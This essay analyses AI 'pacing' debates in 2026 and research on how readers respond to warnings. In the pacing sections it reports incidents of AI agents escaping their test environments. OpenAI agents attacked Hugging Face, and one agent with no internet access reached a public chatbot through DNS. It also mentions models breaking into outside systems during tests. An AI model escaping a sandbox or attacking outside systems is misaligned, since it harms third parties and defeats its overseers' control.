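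Polls since 2023 have found that most Americans favour slowing or restricting AI development. On 3 April 2023 YouGov told more than 20,000 adults about the Future of Life Institute's letter and asked if they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development"; 69 per cent supported it. The research group Rethink Priorities found 51 per cent support with a question that also mentioned experts who disagreed with the letter. In a Gallup survey of April and May 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. That autumn the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 adults, and 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proved safe and controllable, or should never be developed. AP-NORC reported in October 2026 that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

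These questions differ too much to show a trend. A person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a ban, and people who have just read that a thousand experts are worried will tend to agree with them. But a majority already favored slowing down in the spring of 2023, when no company slowed down, so public opinion alone cannot explain what happened in 2026.

### From July to September 2026

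On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter, which later reached 1,386 signatures. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. Unlike the 2023 letter, theirs did not ask anyone to stop. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, wrote that pacing would work only if it was international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

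The request was mild, so employers could easily accept it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about the AI industry, reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic endorsed the letter and that Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders signed it.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *How to pace the US frontier* that they spent most of the week after the letter working out how a government could carry out its request. They use "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country may build AI above a given level of capability. At that point, the letter had led only to another piece of writing.

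Eight days before the letter came out, OpenAI discovered that hundreds of its AI agents, which were supposed to be confined to a test environment, were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in late July. It explained the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the attack and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in the Chinese business news service Yicai, reported that the largest planned training run was still on hold. Altman still expected to release new models soon, but said the delay would affect later ones.

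In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was behaving responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Goertzel called the risk "suddenly, somehow, the topic of the hour". By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, and Bengio was urging people who cared about safety to leave the leading companies.

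On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis agreed more cautiously. Eight days later, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). For the second time, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models until it had fixed the gap.

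### Anthropic's six weeks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation and some steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the finished model from theft and make it behave more reliably. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

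The AI Futures Project put the delay into its forecasting model. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

In the model, an AI's ability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the training software uses that power. Researchers improve the software by running experiments, which require computers, coding, and good judgement about what to try. AI increasingly helps with the coding and the judgement, so better AI speeds up the research that leads to still better AI. Nobody knows how strong this effect is, so the forecasters run the model many times with different assumptions and take the middle result.

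Postponing one training run does little to this loop because the research continues. When the run starts in January, it will use better methods than it would have used in November. The main loss is the help that researchers would have had from the new model in the meantime, and they still have the previous one. A rough calculation shows what the estimate implies. If working with the older model makes research 6 per cent slower for six weeks, the company loses

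42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days.

Amodei also proposed that the law make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day version. This could do more, because the wait applies to every generation, and a company that always has to work with slightly older AI falls a little further behind each time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model and got delays longer than the waits. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, preferred to limit the share of its computers that a company may use to make AI more capable.

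| Measure | Estimated delay | Delay to what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months | full automation of AI research | Lifland |
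| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent cap on computing for capabilities research | about a year | an "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

The estimates agree partly because they share a model or come from the same small group. The dates the group starts from are also very uncertain. Three months after publishing the model, the AI Futures Project said that its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029, a revision far larger than the effect of Anthropic's delay. The comparison between measures is more believable than any single figure. In almost any reasonable model, most of the time in a pause is not lost if research continues.

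The figure of two or three days also measures only how long dangerous AI is postponed. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent a foreign government from stealing the model, the delay could be very valuable even though dangerous AI arrives at nearly the same time. But in his September essay Amodei hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two", and nothing Anthropic has adopted comes close to that.

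### What made them slow down

The essay announced Anthropic's decision to delay but did not cause it. Amodei had worked on AI's risks since 2016, so the question is whether other people's writing had influenced the company by November. One reason he gave for wanting to slow down was the sudden speed of progress since the summer. He also wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, though Anthropic had disclosed that summer that its models had broken into outside systems during tests.

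OpenAI's reasons are better documented, and they had little to do with public letters. It stopped training after an incident in July and another in September, and said so both times. It would almost certainly have done the same without the employees' letter. The letter may have influenced OpenAI's wording, since the company used "pacing" in its headline three weeks later. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) adds another possible pressure in its headline, a threat by Senator Bernie Sanders to act in the Senate.

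Outsiders cannot rule out less creditable reasons for pausing. Liu Xiaojie notes that OpenAI's investors were disappointed with its growth that summer, and quotes internet users who wondered if "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between models. Another replied that it was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety work, which would be a large sacrifice just to keep up a pretence.

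Some people had also become less afraid of China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argued in October that the United States had about nine times as much AI computing power as China and could therefore slow down without giving up much.

Older warnings may still have had a slower effect, through the companies' own safety rules. In August OpenAI was responding partly to a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities first published in December 2023, nine months after the pause letter. Anthropic had published similar rules in September 2023. People who had taken the warnings seriously helped write these rules, and without them OpenAI might have treated Astra's hacking ability as a selling point. This is probably the best argument that public warnings delayed anything, though the companies employed safety researchers before 2023 and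 might have written the rules without the letter.

The incidents persuaded people because they were actual events. In 2023 a company could call the danger speculative, but that was much harder after agents had attacked another firm. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people grew far more alarmed as details of the Hugging Face attack came out. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to attempt some slowdown for the same reason, but calls the consensus fragile because nobody has settled what pacing would involve.

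### The essay in *Qiushi*

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the problems of governing AI globally. It warned that the most advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Earlier that month, China's economic planning agency had promised to speed up AI legislation.

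Claims about danger can therefore cross borders, as claims about rivalry do. Some Chinese scientists had been making them for years. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the heads of the American companies. The essay's language about models escaping constraints suggests that it drew on news of the summer's incidents in American laboratories, so it may have been a response to those events more than to anyone's warning. The editors of a Party journal also have reason to dwell on the failings of American companies. The essay does not order a slowdown, but it does make it harder to argue that Chinese officials care only about winning.

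### Who gains from a slower race

When the leading companies ask for rules, people suspect that they want to keep competitors out. David Sacks, the adviser who had argued for selling American chips to China, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because outside tests and risk assessments take up a larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's. Liu Xiaojie reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, an expense that a rich company can afford more easily.

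Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's sincerity doesn't matter, because no one can make a company's interests match the public's. He said in September that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. He also rejected Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank regulators, since banks obey their regulators because they fear serious penalties.

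Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the November announcement of its delay, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter, which cites Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence that the delay was profitable, but it counts against calling the delay a great sacrifice.

The details of Amodei's proposals fit the accusation less well. A waiting period for models much stronger than existing ones would mainly delay the leading company. A company two months behind could close much of the gap while the leader waited 60 days, which is why Musk's critics thought a pause would suit him in 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei opposing two things that large companies often want from a federal law. Amodei would let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and he would not protect companies from lawsuits merely because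 they had complied. But he also wants to keep the controls on selling chips to China, which hold back competitors.

In November, Amodei also asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally, which partly answers Karpf's complaint about penalties. Lifland supports that power even though officials would have to make disputed judgements, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Until a legislature acts, each company can end its own pause at any time.

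## How readers take a warning

Readers act on the parts of a warning that they believe and can use, whatever its author intended. William Laurence wrote about uranium in 1940 to alarm officials in Washington, but it was a mineralogist in Moscow who acted on the article. Sam Altman praised Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of superintelligence and a few months later proposed a laboratory that would build powerful AI before Google did. Neither Laurence nor Bostrom had asked for these responses, which matters when people are deciding whom to blame.

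A reader may believe a warning's claim about what a technology can do but disregard its claim about the danger. Someone who reads that AI could soon help design a plague might conclude only that AI will soon be very good at biology, and buy shares in a drug company. The warning has then done nothing to prevent a plague. It therefore makes more sense to judge a warning by what its readers believe and want after reading it, which researchers can measure, than by its author's sincerity.

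### Fear and a feasible request

Psychologists have run experiments on frightening health messages since the 1950s. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to scare people into following a recommendation. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 248 samples containing 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with others who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards the recommendation. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect.

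The messages worked about twice as well when they assured people that they could do what was recommended, or that doing it would help (an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 without such assurance). Recommending a single action, such as getting vaccinated, also worked better than recommending a habit, such as regular exercise. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening did not increase its effect in the 21 samples that tested this.

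The comparison between 0.43 and 0.21 is weaker evidence than the overall average because it mostly compares different groups of studies, which may have differed in other ways. Fear appeals also recommend an action by definition, so the result is more about whether the recommended action looks feasible than whether there is one.

Researchers still disagree about how well frightening messages work. The University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* cites a 2013 meta-analysis of six studies, in which a threat had an effect only when people felt able to act. That supports telling people what they can do, but it doesn't prove that they will do it. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that frightening messages often improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and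 it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

Most of this research concerns smoking, driving, disease and similar risks, which people can reduce by changing their own habits. Nobody can stop an AI company that way, so it is harder to tell readers honestly that their actions will help. After *The Day After*, people had the same doubt about whether campaigning against nuclear war would help.

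### Tests of warnings about AI

Critics often complain that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, with a few lines of text, about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group, which saw none.

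The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people thought more likely in any case. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result that the larger third experiment did not replicate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this as evidence that extinction stories don't simply distract individuals from immediate harms, but points out that the stories could still affect what institutions fund and regulate.

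The experiments are less useful for showing whether readers keep the capability claim and drop the danger claim. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI would cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it, so a higher score could mean that people were more afraid of AI, more impressed by it, or both.

Arguments seem to move people less than headlines do. AI Impacts, a research group, asked people for the probability that AI would lead to disaster before and after they read an argument. In the main round of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. In an earlier round, where the researchers printed counterarguments below the argument, three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it (21 against 7). The appeal to expert opinion, which campaigners often use, did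 worst, according to AI Impacts.

Expert warnings had similar trouble in the summer of 2026, when the research firm Engagious tested scripts on groups of liberal and conservative men and women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable", but it had also rewritten other parts of the script, so the story may not explain the whole effect.

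Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that messages about jobs and children were the most effective and that extinction was the least effective of six themes. They asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and picked the best and worst in each. This method only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people who would otherwise have read nothing.

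Trippenbach and his colleagues explain the result partly by a theory that people reminded of death cling to what they already believe. Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested several of that theory's predictions and found no support for them. A simpler explanation is that people respond to threats that affect them or their families. In a 1965 experiment that Tannenbaum and colleagues include, a threat to men's families was persuasive, whereas a threat to the nation had almost no effect. But each comparison involved fewer than thirty men.

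Some informal tests report much larger effects. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52 per cent of readers became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 89 people who attended a Harvard discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave a median risk estimate of 70 per cent afterwards. These people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so they are a poor guide to how others would react.

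### Adding a rival

The prospect of a foreign rival can raise Americans' support for developing AI. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in the spring of 2025, and 39 per cent supported developing weapons that use AI, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Support rose to 53 per cent when Gallup asked what they would think if another country were developing them. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people twice whether they wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. Support rose from 19 per cent to 33 per cent after they had considered the threat of China leading the world in AI.

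Both polls asked the second question of people who had already answered the first, and some may have changed their answer because they thought the pollster expected it. A randomised experiment avoids this problem. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on a survey of 2,000 Americans, researchers randomly assigned people to read different short news articles or none. An article quoting a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China made little difference to what people wanted. Another, which quoted Elon Musk saying that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, reduced agreement with more military spending on AI by 27 per cent.

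That is encouraging for anyone who wants to warn about a race, but all the participants, including the comparison group, were first told that leading analysts believed a race between the United States and China was beginning. This may be why the official's article added so little. A third article made the same point about war but quoted Stephen Hawking on the good of all humanity, and it had no clear effect either. The 27 per cent may be partly due to Musk or to chance.

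*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) describes a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, in which those who saw more risk in AI were keener on military uses of it. The survey's designers had expected the opposite. In a separate seven-country survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who saw more risk were also more supportive of regulation. These correlations do not show how a warning would affect anyone, but they fit the idea that some people take "dangerous" to mean "powerful", and want their own government both to regulate AI and to have it.

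The enemy's identity may matter less to readers than what the enemy is building. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from the Peace Research Center Prague, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support for using the weapons depended on what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, but not on whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

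When made to choose in an April 2026 poll, a majority of American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar poll, paid for by a campaign of artists and writers, and notes that people in power have approached the race quite differently from voters.

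### The readers whom surveys miss

That difference is the main limitation of all this research. Surveys measure the opinion of the average citizen, while the people who might speed up a technology or misuse it are a few founders, officials and attackers. If the four groups in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were equal in size, about 2,700 people saw the headlines about extinction. Suppose that one reader in 10,000 would respond to such headlines by starting an AI laboratory. The chance that the experiments included even one such person is

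1 − 0.9999²⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.24,

and that person's answers would have vanished into the average. An experiment could correctly find that a warning makes the public more cautious and miss the one reader who went off to build the thing.

Voters matter more when a warning delays a technology than when it speeds one up, because they can press a government to restrict it. Message tests are therefore better at measuring the good a warning might do than the harm. Even then, officials may not react as voters do, as the American war games suggest for nuclear weapons.

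Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to testing the right people. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly AI researchers, and 111 took part. Each read one of four passages, chosen at random, which was either a warning, such as an extract from Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", or an ordinary magazine article about AI. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

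When Field asked what was implausible or problematic about the reading, one participant complained that the United States was copying Europe's restrictions while "the enemy nations" were overtaking it. This person may well have thought so already, but the comment at least shows that someone who works on AI can respond to a passage chosen for a study of safety by talking about competition between countries.

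### What writers can do

People who write warnings have drawn practical lessons from this, beginning with whom to address. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a survey that sorted about 10,000 people in five countries into twenty groups by attitude. They recommend concentrating on two groups that worry about AI and are unusually willing to vote, campaign or complain. A warning about a technical flaw may only need to reach the few engineers who can repair it. But a small audience can ignore a warning without anyone noticing, as Theodore Taylor found in 1966. A published text will also reach people its author did not choose.

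The fear-appeal studies support attaching to a warning a request that readers can carry out. Engagious found that conservatives accepted specific measures, such as making companies report incidents, more readily than "more regulation". The request also directs frightened readers toward either slowing the technology or speeding it up. Einstein's 1939 letter made clear, feasible requests for uranium ore and faster experiments. A feasible request may also be too small for the danger. Someone who has signed a petition against superintelligence may feel that they have done their part, though the petition is very unlikely to stop it.

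Writers who want attention in Washington will be tempted to mention China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, told Transformer that officials there have an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, accepts that an us-versus-them story wins government support but argues that it also gives China a reason to join the race. Others can use the same story for their own purposes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules.

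The usual advice is to leave out a rivalry claim unless there is good evidence for it, and to say how strong the evidence is. Following this advice may lose the writer some influential readers. Even when the writer leaves the claim out, readers sometimes bring up China themselves. Some of the conservative men in Engagious's groups worried that nothing would restrain China if America regulated its own companies. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so a writer could answer the worry by calling for one.

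Writers can also leave out details that would help a reader carry out an attack. Biosecurity specialists already do this, and most voters do not need such details to support a law. Omitting them may make the writer less convincing, which is why Taylor went into some detail.

Finally, a writer can test a draft on people outside the field. Engagious dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber after finding that AI users did not think this was happening to them. A writer without a research budget could ask a few strangers to restate the message, then ask what they would do about it if they ran a company or a defence ministry. The second question matters more for acceleration, although strangers can only guess what a real minister would do. Testing also takes time, and it is a bad idea for a text that may be too dangerous to share.

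### One warning in three versions

Here is an invented warning of two sentences:

> AI will soon be able to design weapons that no army can defend against. China is racing to build it, and we are running out of time.

The first sentence describes what the weapons can do, though it sounds like a warning of danger. They threaten whoever does not have them, so an official who believes the claim has a reason to get them first. In the second sentence, the author names a rival and a deadline but doesn't ask for anything. The author may have wanted a treaty, but most officials will respond with a crash programme. An investor might buy shares in an AI company. A Chinese official who reads the warning learns that Americans believe they are in a race.

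A second version changes the danger and adds a request:

> AI may soon be able to design new weapons, and its own developers cannot reliably control it. Ask your representative to require independent testing before companies release more powerful systems.

A warning that no one could control powerful AI encourages readers to contact a politician. It also makes winning the race to build it less attractive, since the winner could not control what it owned. But an ambitious founder still learns from the warning that powerful AI is close, and a confident one may decide to start a more careful company. OpenAI's founders reasoned in much the same way.

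The third version starts from an event:

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked another company. Readers can ask their representatives to require companies to report such incidents and let outsiders test their systems.

Going by Engagious's results, this version would probably persuade more conservatives than the second, and it contains no prediction for a sceptic to reject. It encourages readers to support a fairly modest law, but also to think of AI as a computer security problem, which a company could solve by hiring better security staff. If the writer mainly fears new weapons, this version omits the main reason for writing.

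### Manipulation and the unforeseen reader

One objection to the third version is that writers who choose their words to persuade each audience may give reasons other than their own. Engagious planned from the start to raise problems people already cared about, then "harness that credibility" to introduce catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues want to campaign on jobs and children partly because this could create demand for rules that also reduce more extreme dangers. A parent who joined a campaign to protect children from chatbots might reasonably feel used on discovering that its organisers were mainly trying to prevent human extinction.

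Angry readers may also stop listening. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes 1953 research in which the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach found that some frightened people turned against whoever had frightened them, while others stopped paying attention or played down the threat.

All writers choose what to emphasise, and they can do so honestly if they believe every reason they give and are content for each audience to see what they told the others. Someone campaigning about children can say openly that they also worry about extinction. Saying so may do the campaign little harm. Engagious's participants supported its six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, and Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about extinction made people care less about present harms. To be completely fair, a writer would also include the counterarguments. When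 AI Impacts printed them, most of the people who changed their estimates became less worried, so a writer who includes them will probably persuade fewer people and should accept that.

An author can't identify in advance the rare individual reader who will matter most, but can often foresee the kind of reader. Laurence could not have known that his article would reach Moscow, and no focus group would have told him. But he could reasonably have expected that a story about German uranium research might alarm other governments as well as the American one. For each sentence, an author can ask what somebody with money or an army would do if they believed only that sentence.

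That check will catch some mistakes, but it cannot make a true and important capability claim safe. If a weapon really is possible, any wording that convinces voters of this may also convince a general. The author then has to decide whether to publish at all. Withholding the work also carries a risk, because a reader nobody foresaw might equally have used it to prevent the harm. Sometimes the helpful reader and the harmful one are the same person. Elon Musk, one of Bostrom's readers, funded AI safety research and also helped found OpenAI. Even if the book influenced both decisions, it is hard to see how Bostrom could have reworded it to encourage the first without the second.
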